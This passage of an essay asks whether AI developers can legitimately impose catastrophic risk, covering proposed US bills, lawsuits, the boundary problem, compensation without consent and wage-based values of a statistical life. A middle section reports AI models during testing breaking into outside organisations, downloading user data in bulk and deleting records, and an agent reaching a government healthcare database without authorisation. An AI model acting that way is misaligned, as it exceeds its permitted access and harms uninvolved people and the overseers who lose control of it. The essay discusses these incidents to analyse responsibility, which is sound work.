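Of the candidates considered so far, only legislatures could force a developer to stop. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason*, argues that the ban would cover existing systems. That month Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

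Other members of Congress would let development continue but give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, each of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department:

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would create a licensing system, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
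- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of these bills is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

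If an official does nothing, a model stays off the market under the bills that require a licence, but can be released under those that give officials a power to block it. Licensing is therefore closer to the Future of Life Institute's demand and to Steigleder and Häggström's views on who should bear the burden of proof. It also makes permission easier to identify, because a licence is a public act with a date and a responsible official. However, a slow or timid regulator could hold back a useful and harmless model indefinitely.

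A licence would still be far from a popular decision, because voters elect Congress, Congress would give the power to the Commerce Department, and officials there would rely on evaluators to tell them what a model can do. Evaluators are the right people to measure a model's abilities, but someone must also decide how much danger is unacceptable, a judgement Shrader-Frechette refused to leave to experts. Congress could keep that judgement by writing a maximum risk into law, or by requiring the regulator to publish one and defend it at a hearing. Without such a standard, the public would only have authorised an agency to decide how much risk to accept.

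### Whether silence is permission

Developers can reply that the public has given its permission through its representatives. They can argue that people in a free society may do whatever the law does not forbid, and that legislators know about AI. Congress could pass a law if it wanted frontier development to stop, and it has not done so.

For most products, it is reasonable to presume that the public has authorised whatever the law does not prohibit. A company can sell a new kind of bicycle without a vote of Congress, and a legislature that had to approve every invention would have little time for other work. But a lack of prohibition shows only that an act is legal, not that the public has authorised it. Many uses of asbestos were legal before governments regulated it, but that did not mean the workers who breathed it had accepted the risk.

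The philosopher A. John Simmons describes when silence can count as consent. In his example, the chairman of a meeting proposes a new time for the next one, asks for objections and hears none. Silence counts there because everyone knows that the chairman is asking for consent and how long they have to object, objecting is easy, and nobody suffers badly for doing it. Congress is in a different situation. A bill can fail because the two chambers disagree, a minority in the Senate delays it, the president vetoes it or the session ends. Nobody has set a date after which inaction will count as approval.

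Congress is also still debating AI and has not decided what to do. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. If Congress fully debated a ban and voted it down, developers could point to a real decision, at least for Americans.

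They have a better argument from the presidency, because an elected president's policy is a public decision in a way that congressional delay is not. Hendrix reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown and that the president said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, writes that Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves while expressing some openness to guardrails. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so officials already have some influence over releases.

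It is still weak authority for a risk of extinction. People vote for a president for many reasons, and in the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 67% of US adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. That disapproval does not make his policy illegitimate, since presidents often do unpopular things within their powers. A greater weakness is that no one has published a limit on the danger, so a voter can support leading China in AI without having been asked about a 2% chance that everyone dies.

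### Asking a court to stop development

People frustrated with legislators can sue. On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing their most advanced models further. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health or enjoyment. They cite the executives' own warnings about the destruction of civilisation as evidence.

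Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. It notes that as of November 13 no court had ruled on the allegations.

In Pettit's terms, a lawsuit is a way to contest a power without first winning an election. The plaintiffs do not need to show that most people agree with them, and a court can order a company to stop, which a poll cannot do. But nobody elected the four organisations to represent the public, and a judge would decide whether the companies had broken Californian law, not how much risk people are willing to accept, so a ruling for the companies would not mean that anybody had consented to the risk.

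Success would raise the opposite worry, that one judge had halted an industry that elected politicians had chosen to leave alone. That is less troubling than it sounds because California or Congress could change the law afterwards, which would return the decision to elected representatives. A halt is also easier to reverse than a catastrophe, though it could cost the companies a lot of money and delay benefits to other people. A court that took both points seriously might prefer a temporary order to a permanent one.

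States have a somewhat better claim to speak for the people exposed, because voters elect most attorneys general. Florida's request for outside oversight of OpenAI was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states have separately asked courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. These cases also concern harm to users, including children who allegedly received advice on hurting themselves, so a court could grant some of what the states want without considering a global catastrophe.

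### The other 96 per cent

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even a unanimous vote of its citizens to accept a global risk would leave the other 96% exposed to a risk they had no part in authorising. Political theorists call the problem of deciding who should get a vote the boundary problem. A group cannot solve it by voting, because it would first have to decide who may take part in that vote.

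The participation principle suggests that the answer is to include everyone the decision seriously affects. This question already arises for AI. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, cites a report that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Australians have no vote in American elections, and few of them had any say in how OpenAI tested its models.

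Critics of the principle object that it applies too widely. American interest rates affect borrowers in Brazil, but few people think Brazilians should elect the Federal Reserve. Defenders could restrict the principle to grave physical dangers, as critics of superintelligence can restrict the veto to a few projects. The two cases also differ because Brazil can use its own policies to protect itself from American interest rates, but not from a global AI catastrophe.

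The boundary problem is also less serious when a country refuses a risk than when it permits one. If Congress licensed superintelligence, it would be accepting a risk on behalf of billions of people who never elected it. A ban would not expose foreigners to a new danger, and a country can normally stop its own companies from endangering people abroad without asking those people first. Foreigners could complain that a ban delayed a cure for their diseases, but that is normally a weaker complaint than one about being put in danger.

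Talks between the United States and China would widen the group considerably. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the American side announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary had also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks.

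The United States and China together have a little over a fifth of the world's people. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, and so few details of the two governments' talks have been published that neither public could know what its government had accepted. The talks do well on the power to refuse, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and the two governments could stop most frontier development if they agreed to. An agreement to prevent dangerous projects would therefore be valuable even though few people had a say in it, but an agreement to let such projects go ahead would have little authority over the other four-fifths of humanity.

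Broader bodies exist, but they have less power. Each state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, so a majority of states could in theory represent well under a tenth of the world's people. Most of the Assembly's resolutions are also not binding. A lottery would represent individuals more evenly. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people from around the world by lot. A similar assembly on AI that matched the world's population would have about four Americans, 17 Chinese members and 79 people from elsewhere. Its members could hear evidence and recommend a limit on the risk, but the American and Chinese governments would still have to enforce it on developers.

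## Whether payment can replace consent

A developer that has no permission from the people it endangers, or from any body that represents them, could offer to pay them instead. Payment is easier to arrange than consent because a court can order it without anyone's agreement. It could also leave people no worse off. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as compensation, and on whether people have a right to refuse the risk or only a right to be paid for it.

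### Compensation paid and compensation imagined

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) has a long chapter on whether payment can replace consent, as part of an attempt to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that the attempt fails at every step, but most of what Nozick wrote about payment doesn't depend on its success.

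For Nozick, a payment fully compensates a person if, by her own preferences, it leaves her no worse off than she would otherwise have been. If a van knocks down her garden wall, and she would be just as happy with $600 and no wall as with the wall intact, then $600 is full compensation, whatever a builder would charge to replace it. Nozick assumes that she takes reasonable steps to limit the damage. A company that learns of a break-in but leaves the stolen passwords unchanged for a month cannot claim compensation from the intruder for all the harm done that month.

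Economists often use a weaker test, the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Cost-benefit analysis normally relies on this test, since it adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, define economic efficiency by such possible payments and say that people often call it Pareto optimality, although a Pareto improvement in the strict sense makes nobody worse off. Coleman (1992), in *Risks and Wrongs*, recalls having shown that writers on law and economics used "efficiency" ambiguously.

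In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, the 100,000 citizens of a town would each pay an average of $100 for a park, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 people, who each value their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total. Because the gains exceed the losses by $2 million, the park passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if the town seizes the land without paying and leaves each owner $8,000 poorer.

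Nozick requires actual payment in a similar case. If an airport's benefits outweigh the noise, the people who benefit should pay to soundproof nearby houses and cover any remaining loss in the houses' value. An AI developer that claims its models do more good than harm has at best passed the Kaldor-Hicks test, and the people harmed may have received nothing.

### Why not let people cross the line and pay?

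Nozick imagines a boundary around each person, which others may cross with her consent. He asks why they may not cross it without her consent if they compensate her fully. His main answers concern fear and the gains from exchange.

Suppose a company would accept as little as $100 to let an AI developer test a model on one of its servers, and the test is worth $1,000 to the developer. Any price in between would benefit both, and at $550 each would gain $450. If the developer uses the server without asking and then pays full compensation, the company gets $100 and is as well off as before, while the developer keeps the entire $900 surplus. A rule that lets people use others' property without consent and compensate them afterwards therefore sets every price at the level most favourable to the buyer, and Nozick thinks nobody has given a good reason for this. The landowners would have the same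 complaint if the town took their land for $8,000 each and kept the entire $2 million surplus.

A court could try to award the price that the two sides would have agreed on, which Nozick calls market compensation. But the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate. And some people would have refused every offer. By Nozick's definition, no sum fully compensates them, so their complaint is about much more than their share of the gains from a deal.

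Nozick's argument from fear begins with a man who hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000, and thinks the injured person did rather well. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he would spend the month jumping at noises. Even if attackers had to pay their victims for this fear, everyone who was afraid but escaped attack would get nothing. Paying victims to keep quiet would not remove the fear, because people would still know that the system allowed such attacks. Nozick would not be afraid if someone might take his car for a while and pay for the inconvenience, but he concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation.

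Fear is a weaker basis for a prohibition than the unfair division of gains. Nozick admits that people who grew up with frequent, random attacks might learn to tolerate them. Businesses already expect criminals to attack their computers, so learning that a laboratory's test models could do the same may not frighten them much more. It would be strange if being used to attacks gave them less protection. Nozick also gives reasons that do not depend on fear. Allowing people to cross others' boundaries as long as they pay compensation uses people as means, lets others disrupt their plans arbitrarily, and allows someone to cause damage he cannot afford to pay for.

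Nozick still doesn't want to prohibit every boundary crossing without consent. Some crossings are accidental, and sometimes nobody can identify the victim in advance, or finding and asking her would cost more than a valuable act is worth. In such cases it may be permissible to act first and pay afterwards, provided the act does not cause general fear. He has no precise principle for how valuable the act must be, but he allows payment afterwards only where prior consent was impossible or very costly to get. A developer therefore could not rely on paying afterwards merely because it expected people to refuse.

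### A right to refuse or a right to be paid

Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three ways the law can protect an entitlement, such as the right to a piece of land or to clean air. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price she accepts, so she can refuse. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it if they pay a value set by a court or another public body, even if she would have demanded more. If the entitlement is inalienable, she may not sell it even to a willing buyer. For example, the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery. The same house can come under a property rule when a neighbour wants to buy it, a liability rule when the government takes it for public use, and inalienability while its owner is too drunk to make a valid sale.

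The case for liability rules is mostly practical. If the town needs every landowner's agreement, some may hold out for more than $10,000 to get part of the surplus. If enough of them do, the price will exceed $10 million and there will be no park. Drivers, meanwhile, cannot negotiate in advance with everyone they might injure. A liability rule lets the park and the traffic go ahead. For AI, it would also prevent one objector from blocking a project that might benefit billions of people.

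Calabresi and Melamed then argue that a thief should have to pay more than the value of what he takes. One reason is that thieves often escape, but Calabresi and Melamed think this should hold even if every thief were caught. A court can only estimate what the goods were worth to their owner, so a thief's willingness to pay that estimate does not prove that he values them more than the owner does. The thief also knew what he wanted and who owned it, so he could have made an offer. Criminal penalties discourage people from turning property rules into liability rules at will.

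*Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that a liability rule lets people compel a transfer to themselves and pay damages. Compensation without consent would leave the right not to be endangered protected only by a rule of this kind. A person could demand money from a developer, which may be worth a lot to her, but she could not refuse the risk. She would have lost the power to decide, which Shrader-Frechette's consent requirement was meant to protect.

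Letting payment replace consent also raises the question of who should have the power to force a sale. When a town takes land for a park, a public body has decided that the purpose justifies it, and the owners can usually challenge that decision. If an AI developer could endanger people without their consent as long as it paid them, a private company would have a similar power and could use it for its own purposes.

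### When people forbidden to take risks are owed something

Some people could not meet a requirement to pay because they have neither the money nor the insurance to cover the harm they might cause. Nozick asks whether others may forbid them to impose the risk. A ban would limit their freedom even if they would never have hurt anyone.

Nozick gives the example of a man with epilepsy who might drive all his life without an accident. Other people may forbid him to drive for their own safety, but in a society that depends on cars, this puts him at a serious disadvantage. Nozick's "principle of compensation" requires them to compensate him for that disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. They owe him only for the disadvantage compared with a normal life, not for everything he would have gained by driving.

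Calabresi and Melamed describe a similar rule for pollution, under which neighbours may stop a factory from polluting if they compensate it. In their example, the factory burns cheap coal, pollutes a very wealthy district, employs poor workers and sells mostly to poor customers. A court order that closed the factory would protect the wealthy homeowners but harm the workers and customers, so it might be better for the homeowners to pay for cleaner coal.

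A public that banned superintelligence would not necessarily owe its developers money. Nozick denies that people must compensate a manufacturer for forbidding an unusually dangerous process, or a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on them. Unlike driving, training frontier models is not an ordinary part of most people's lives. A developer that lost its most profitable option could still sell other products. It might object that it was only earning a living, like everyone else, and Nozick concedes that his principle depends awkwardly on how one describes an activity. A blind person would have a better claim to compensation if a broad ban took away the chatbot that reads her letters and left her with no substitute. The people made safer by the ban should then help pay for a human reader.

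### What people still owe after overriding a right

Hansson's shopkeeper may be owed a new window even though the person who broke the old one did nothing wrong. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, holds that someone with good reason to override a right may also have to seek the holder's release in advance. If the harm is compensable, that person may have to buy the right from the holder, or compensate the holder afterwards if it was impossible to ask first. In an earlier essay, Thomson imagined a child who will die without a drug that its owner, who is out of town, keeps in a locked box on the porch. The rescuers may break open the box, but they should expect to pay for what they take. If the owner had been at home, they should at least have asked first.

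An industry that imposes risks on people who did not choose them may owe them more than money. Hansson and Peterson (2001), in *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, identify five main types of duty that can remain in such cases: to compensate those people, keep them informed, make improvements, search for knowledge about the risks and show an appropriate attitude. They think these duties can overcome "at least in part" the conflict between an individual's right not to be exposed to risk and an organisation's right to operate. Peterson and Hansson (2004), in *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies*, apply the same idea to industrial plants near people's homes.

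If an industrial plant leaks and its owners pay every household nearby but never explain the leak, look for its cause or repair the valve, the neighbours are still exposed to another leak. An AI developer that keeps training and testing new models could likewise cause harm again, so its duties to find out what went wrong and to improve may matter more to the people at risk than the money.

### Harms that no payment can make good

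A harm is incompensable if no payment can make up for it to the person harmed. Death is the clearest example, because money paid to a dead woman's family may help with their loss but does not compensate her.

Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, concludes that when money can fully repair an injury, society can wait until it happens and then make the people who benefited from the risk pay. But when the risk is of death or another devastating injury, the arrangement has to be fair from the moment someone imposes the risk. Keating therefore defends stricter precautions than cost-benefit analysis would recommend. These precautions would eliminate significant risks, either entirely or as far as possible without crippling the activity.

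*Equity and Compensation*, the introduction to a group of papers on hazardous technologies, describes a related disagreement. Howard Kunreuther argues that compensation can substitute for reducing a risk. Roger Kasperson answers that compensation cannot restore potential victims to the condition they were in before the hazard existed, so regulators should first reduce the hazard to the lowest practicable level. Kasperson has the better case where the harm is death, at least if the company plans to pay only after an accident.

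Payment beforehand is more promising because the person is alive to receive it. Nozick shows how even a payment to a dead person's estate could benefit her during her life. Suppose the law awards $1 million to the estate of anyone killed by a certain activity, and a woman runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from it. The expected value of her claim is:

0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100

A company that buys many such claims might pay her $95 for hers now. If she thinks $95 is worth the extra risk, she is no worse off by her own judgement at the time. Nozick accepts that this arrangement would not fully compensate anyone who died, but thinks each person might find it reasonably satisfactory in advance. Workers who accept higher wages for dangerous jobs supposedly make a similar bargain.

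But this case depends heavily on her agreement. If $95 arrives in the post without it, nobody knows whether the money is enough. She might have wanted $5,000 or refused any offer. Her price for a small risk is also a poor guide to her price for a large one, since a person who takes $100 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would probably not accept $1 million for certain death. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody could collect on the claim, so it would have no resale value.

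### The organisations that AI models entered

Most of the harm in the 2026 intrusions was the kind money can repair. Anthropic reported three cases in July. In the one it considered most serious, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, according to Anthropic's September assessment. The developer could pay the affected company for staff time, rebuilt systems and lost business. That money would not automatically reach the users whose data the model copied, and some of them might value their privacy more than any payment.

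If a developer had deliberately chosen these organisations as targets, payment afterwards would not have been enough, just as a thief's offer to pay for the goods does not excuse the theft. The developer could have asked them first. Companies often hire security testers to attack their systems, and agree beforehand on what the testers may touch and what they will charge.

Anthropic had not chosen those affected and did not know that its tests could reach them, so the intrusions were more like road accidents. If a developer isolates its tests properly and the tests are valuable enough, prompt notice, repair and full payment could make a small remaining risk of repairable damage acceptable.

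These tests did not meet that standard. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of every route to the internet and live monitoring of the tests could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely. The open connection added danger without any benefit, so payment would be owed for a mistake and would not make the exposure permissible in retrospect. The British AI Security Institute, by contrast, gave its agent internet access on purpose and had a reason for doing so. It cannot say that it was unaware of the connection, and it could have sought consent from the owners of any systems it expected the agent to approach.

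Paying afterwards also works only if somebody discovers the damage. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) also reports that the earliest of the three intrusions dated from April, and that the two organisations Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, those organisations might never have sought compensation. A developer that has to pay only for the harm it finds would save money by not looking, so the duty to compensate needs to come with a duty to search for harm.

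By Hansson and Peterson's standards, Anthropic did several things right. It notified the three organisations on July 27, three days after identifying the intrusions, and began helping the two it could reach to repair the damage. It later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes including better monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testing partners. The company also gave some evidence of an appropriate attitude in September, when it withdrew part of its July account, saying that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

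Compensation is harder to assess. The July report describes help with repairs but no payment. Chan notes that Anthropic did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot easily ask them whether they consider themselves fully compensated.

The harm could also have been much worse. Anthropic did not choose which real systems its models would reach, and a model that deleted records at a hospital might have caused a patient's death. Notice and repair would have come too late for her, and any payment would have gone to her family. Whether the exposure was permissible depends partly on that possibility, just as Steigleder's Smith was wrong to pull the trigger without knowing that the pistol was empty.

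## Payment in advance and the evidence from wages for dangerous work

A payment made before the tests would at least have reached the hospital patient while she could use it. Many economists believe that ex ante compensation like this is already common, because dangerous jobs pay more than safe ones. If a roofer earns more than an equally skilled carpenter because roofers are more likely to fall to their deaths, the difference is a compensating wage differential, and the roofer keeps it whether or not he falls. If such wages do compensate people for risk, we might also use them to estimate what a developer would owe to everyone its models endanger.

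### From Adam Smith to the value of a statistical life

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the advantages and disadvantages of different jobs tend towards equality, because few people will take unpleasant or dangerous work unless it pays more. *Workplace Pollution* (Shrader-Frechette, 2001) adds that, on Smith's theory, employers have a reason to make work safer, since they can then pay less. The theory assumes that workers know the hazards and have other jobs to choose from. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the modern version as a tied sale, in which workers sell their labour and at the same time buy the features of their job, including its safety.

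Economists estimate the price of safety by comparing the wages of many workers. Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, gives the standard equation:

*w* = α + β*p* + (effects of education, experience and so on)

Here *w* is a worker's annual pay, *p* is the number of deaths per 10,000 workers each year in that kind of job, and β is the extra pay that goes with one more death per 10,000. The value of a statistical life is β divided by the added risk. If β is $1,300, then:

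$1,300 ÷ (1/10,000) = $13 million

Ten thousand workers who each accept $1,300 for an added risk of death receive $13 million in total. On average, one more of them dies each year because of that risk, although none of them agreed to die for $13 million.

Governments use the result to decide how much to spend on safety. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, version effective from March 2026) sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. A crash barrier that should prevent one death is therefore worth building if it costs less than $14.2 million. In January 2026, however, the EPA decided to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits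 of reducing air pollution*).

### Whether dangerous jobs pay more

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, is the best-known defender of these estimates. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) summarises 1,025 of them. The most reliable American estimates use a government census that checks each workplace death against several records. These have a median of $11.1 million, and half fall between $7.2 million and $16.8 million. American estimates based on older data have a median of $4 million, and at least a tenth are negative, which would mean that workers in more dangerous jobs earn less.

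Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, also found negative compensation. They added information about each worker's industry, such as its output value per worker, to a 1982 survey of American households. The evidence of extra pay for danger then became doubtful, and their strongest finding was that non-union workers probably faced higher risks for lower wages. This is only one old survey, but it suggests that the people with the least bargaining power may get no premium.

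Kurt Lavetti's review of the field, *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (2023), describes persistent problems with the credibility of estimates of the extra pay for dangerous work. One is selection. People with valuable skills can get jobs that are both safer and better paid, so a simple comparison makes danger look as if it lowers wages. Researchers tried to solve this by following the same workers over time, but this exposed other biases, because people do not change jobs at random and finding a better one takes time and luck.

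An earlier study by Lavetti and Ian Schmutte, which Mas discusses, shows how much the method matters. They used Brazilian records that linked workers to employers, along with a complete count of deaths at work. The table applies their results to an illustrative salary of $50,000.

| What the comparison holds constant | Extra pay for a 1-in-10,000 risk | Implied value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|
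| Nothing | −$900 | −$9 million |
| Education, experience, race, occupation and industry | $1,400 | $14 million |
| Also each worker's lasting traits | $185 | $1.9 million |
| Also differences between employers | $850 | $8.5 million |

The drop in the third row is odd, because accounting more fully for skill should have raised the premium. It is probably because people who move up from bad jobs tend to gain both safety and pay. Controlling for the employer removes much of this effect. Lavetti and Schmutte prefer the estimate in the last row, which supports some compensation for danger, but a reasonable-looking study that stopped one step earlier would have reported a premium less than a quarter as large.

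Employer power also explains why good pay and safety go together. In Smith's theory, a company that makes a job more dangerous without raising pay loses its workers, but it can keep them if they have nowhere else to go. Mas concludes that more productive companies generally offer both better wages and better conditions, the opposite of the trade that the theory describes. He finds the same pattern with working from home. Employees say they would give up about 8% of their pay for it, yet jobs that offer it pay about 10% more than similar jobs that don't.

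Researchers may also be more likely to publish results that fit the theory. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, calculated that correcting for this bias reduces the average estimate from wage studies by 70% to 80%. According to Mas, Viscusi agrees that the bias is substantial but blames it largely on older studies with poor data on deaths. The Department of Transportation also dropped two of the 15 wage studies it considered for its 2016 guidance, partly because their results were "implausibly high". Mas would prefer researchers and officials to judge a study's quality before they see its results.

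A few natural experiments avoid some of these problems. After Germany banned smoking in bars and restaurants, the daily earnings of people in small part-time jobs there fell by 2.5%, as the theory predicts for work that has become healthier. Some workers plausibly receive extra pay for danger, but the amount is very uncertain, and it is hard to justify telling any particular worker that his wage has already compensated him.

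### The exploitation-avoidance argument

Some economists and lawyers conclude from the theory that if wages fully compensate workers for danger, the government has little reason to regulate safety at work. Dorman and Boden describe and reject this view in *Risk without reward*. A milder conclusion is that workers need less protection than the public. US rules let a nuclear worker receive up to 5,000 millirems of radiation a year, 50 times the limit for a member of the public. Shrader-Frechette thinks policymakers accept this double standard largely because they believe that workers choose the risk and are paid for it.

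She gives the name "exploitation-avoidance argument" to a common defence of this position. It has four steps:

1. Employers can exploit workers who do not know how dangerous a job is, so a free market does not guarantee a fair bargain.
2. Educating workers about the risks corrects this failure.
3. Informed workers who accept a dangerous job for extra pay have freely traded some safety for money.
4. A dangerous workplace is therefore acceptable if its workers are informed and compensated.

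Shrader-Frechette accepts that education matters but denies that information and money are enough. A worker who fully understands the danger may still take the job because there is no other, as in her example of Appalachian miners. She also doubts that employers will provide the education, because workers who knew the truth might leave. This is a good reason to expect employers to be dishonest, but a defender could reply that if informed workers left, employers would have to raise wages, as Smith's theory predicts.

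She tests the argument on 600,000 current and former workers at the nuclear weapons plants and laboratories of the US Department of Energy. Because they worked for a rich government and its contractors, they should have been among the best-informed workers. At the Mound plant in Ohio, a contractor did not analyse workers' biological samples between 1991 and 1994, while they cleaned up dangerous materials. When it finally tested 31 workers, 15 had been contaminated with radioactive actinium, and the contractor kept this from the department for another nine months. Elsewhere, managers applied "correction factors" that made some workers' recorded radiation doses negative. When a dose was unknown, the department often recorded it as zero. Workers who reported safety problems faced threats, demotion or a forced visit to a psychiatrist.

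These workers could not have known what risk they were paid to take, because in many cases their employer did not know either. The case does less damage to the principle that honest employers could inform people. Kniesner and Viscusi cite a study of chemical workers whose estimates of their risk matched the industry's injury rate. They add that not every worker needs to understand the danger, because wages depend mostly on the workers who are close to quitting.

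The two findings probably differ because the hazards differ. Chemical workers can see burns and hear about accidents, but nobody can feel a dose of radiation that may cause cancer 20 years later. Kniesner and Viscusi acknowledge that wage studies generally cover sudden injuries and have very little data on slow illnesses. An AI catastrophe is closer to the radiation case, because people cannot learn how likely it is by watching what happens to their colleagues.

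### People who label disturbing material for AI

AI companies also pay people for harmful work. To build a filter that recognises descriptions of abuse, people have to read and label examples, and the main danger is psychological injury. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported on Kenyans who did this for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama. They labelled descriptions of murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children for a take-home wage of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour.

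The most junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was so explicit. Compensating wage differentials are rarely this visible, and this one was large, at around 40% of basic pay. But all four workers whom *Time* interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Because the salary was so low, even a bonus of that proportion may cover only a small part of the cost of an illness that lasts for years.

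In January 2025, people who had done similar work for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued the company in a federal court in California. They alleged that Scale had misled them about the job when it hired them, then had them write and review material about suicide and child abuse without adequate psychological support. Scale replied that it gave advance notice of sensitive content, let workers opt out at any time and offered them wellness programmes.

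If the workers are right about how Scale hired them, no rate of pay could have made their original consent informed. If Scale is right, whether workers had a real choice depends largely on what happened to those who opted out. A worker who can switch to harmless tasks at similar pay has a real choice, while one who gets no more tasks has much less of one. An employer could make the choice clearer by showing applicants a mild sample first and describing the worst material in plain words. It could also keep paying for treatment after the job ends.

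Defenders of dangerous work reply that forbidding it removes an option from poor people, and that someone who chose the job presumably thought it better than the alternatives. The end of Sama's work for OpenAI partly supports this, and reformers who care about the workers should not be pleased with how it turned out. Sama cancelled the contracts in early 2022, months ahead of schedule, and according to *Time*, some of the workers lost their jobs while others moved to tasks without the $70 bonus.

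But banning a job and making it safer are different policies. According to Mas, researchers found that injuries fell by 9% at workplaces that California's safety agency inspected at random, with no significant change in payroll. Another study of inspections found that wages fell by 2% to 3%, so workers may sometimes pay for their own safety, though this would cost them much less than losing the job. The reply also doesn't justify an employer in hiding the danger, since people can't use an option well if they don't know what it is.

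The evidence from wages for dangerous work helps the developer of a dangerous AI model even less, because nobody offers a subsistence farmer the choice between a safer world and a riskier one with extra money.

### Forty-four trillion dollars

Suppose, all the same, that a developer wanted to pay everyone in the United States in advance for a 1% risk of death. At $13 million per statistical life, the price would be:

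0.01 × $13 million = $130,000 per person

$130,000 × 340 million people = $44.2 trillion

At the official $14.2 million, the total would be about $48 trillion. Both totals are more than the American economy produces in a year.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does a similar calculation with a value of $10 million and gets $100,000 per person, compared with annual output of about $85,000 per person. He uses the result to ask how much society should spend on preventing a disaster. It is a useful rough guide for that purpose, because even if it is several times too high, the corrected figure would still justify substantial spending. But the $44 trillion is misleading as a price that a developer could pay for permission.

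One problem is that the value of a statistical life is a price for small changes in risk. Kniesner and Viscusi put the average risk of death at work in American private industry at 4 in 100,000 a year, so a 1% risk is 250 times as large. A simple model shows how far a constant price goes wrong as the risk grows. Suppose a woman has $2 million to live on for the rest of her life, each doubling of her money is worth the same amount to her, and being dead counts as zero. If her life with wealth *W* is worth 6.5 + ln(*W*/$2 million), her value of a statistical life is $13 million. The least she would accept for a risk of death *p* is the payment *m* that solves:

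(1 − *p*) × (6.5 + ln(1 + *m*/$2 million)) = 6.5

The most she would pay to escape the same risk comes from a similar equation.

| Risk of death | At $13 million per life | Most she would pay to escape it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,300 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| 1% | $130,000 | $126,000 | $136,000 |
| 10% | $1.3 million | $960,000 | $2.1 million |
| 50% | $6.5 million | $1.9 million | $1.3 billion |

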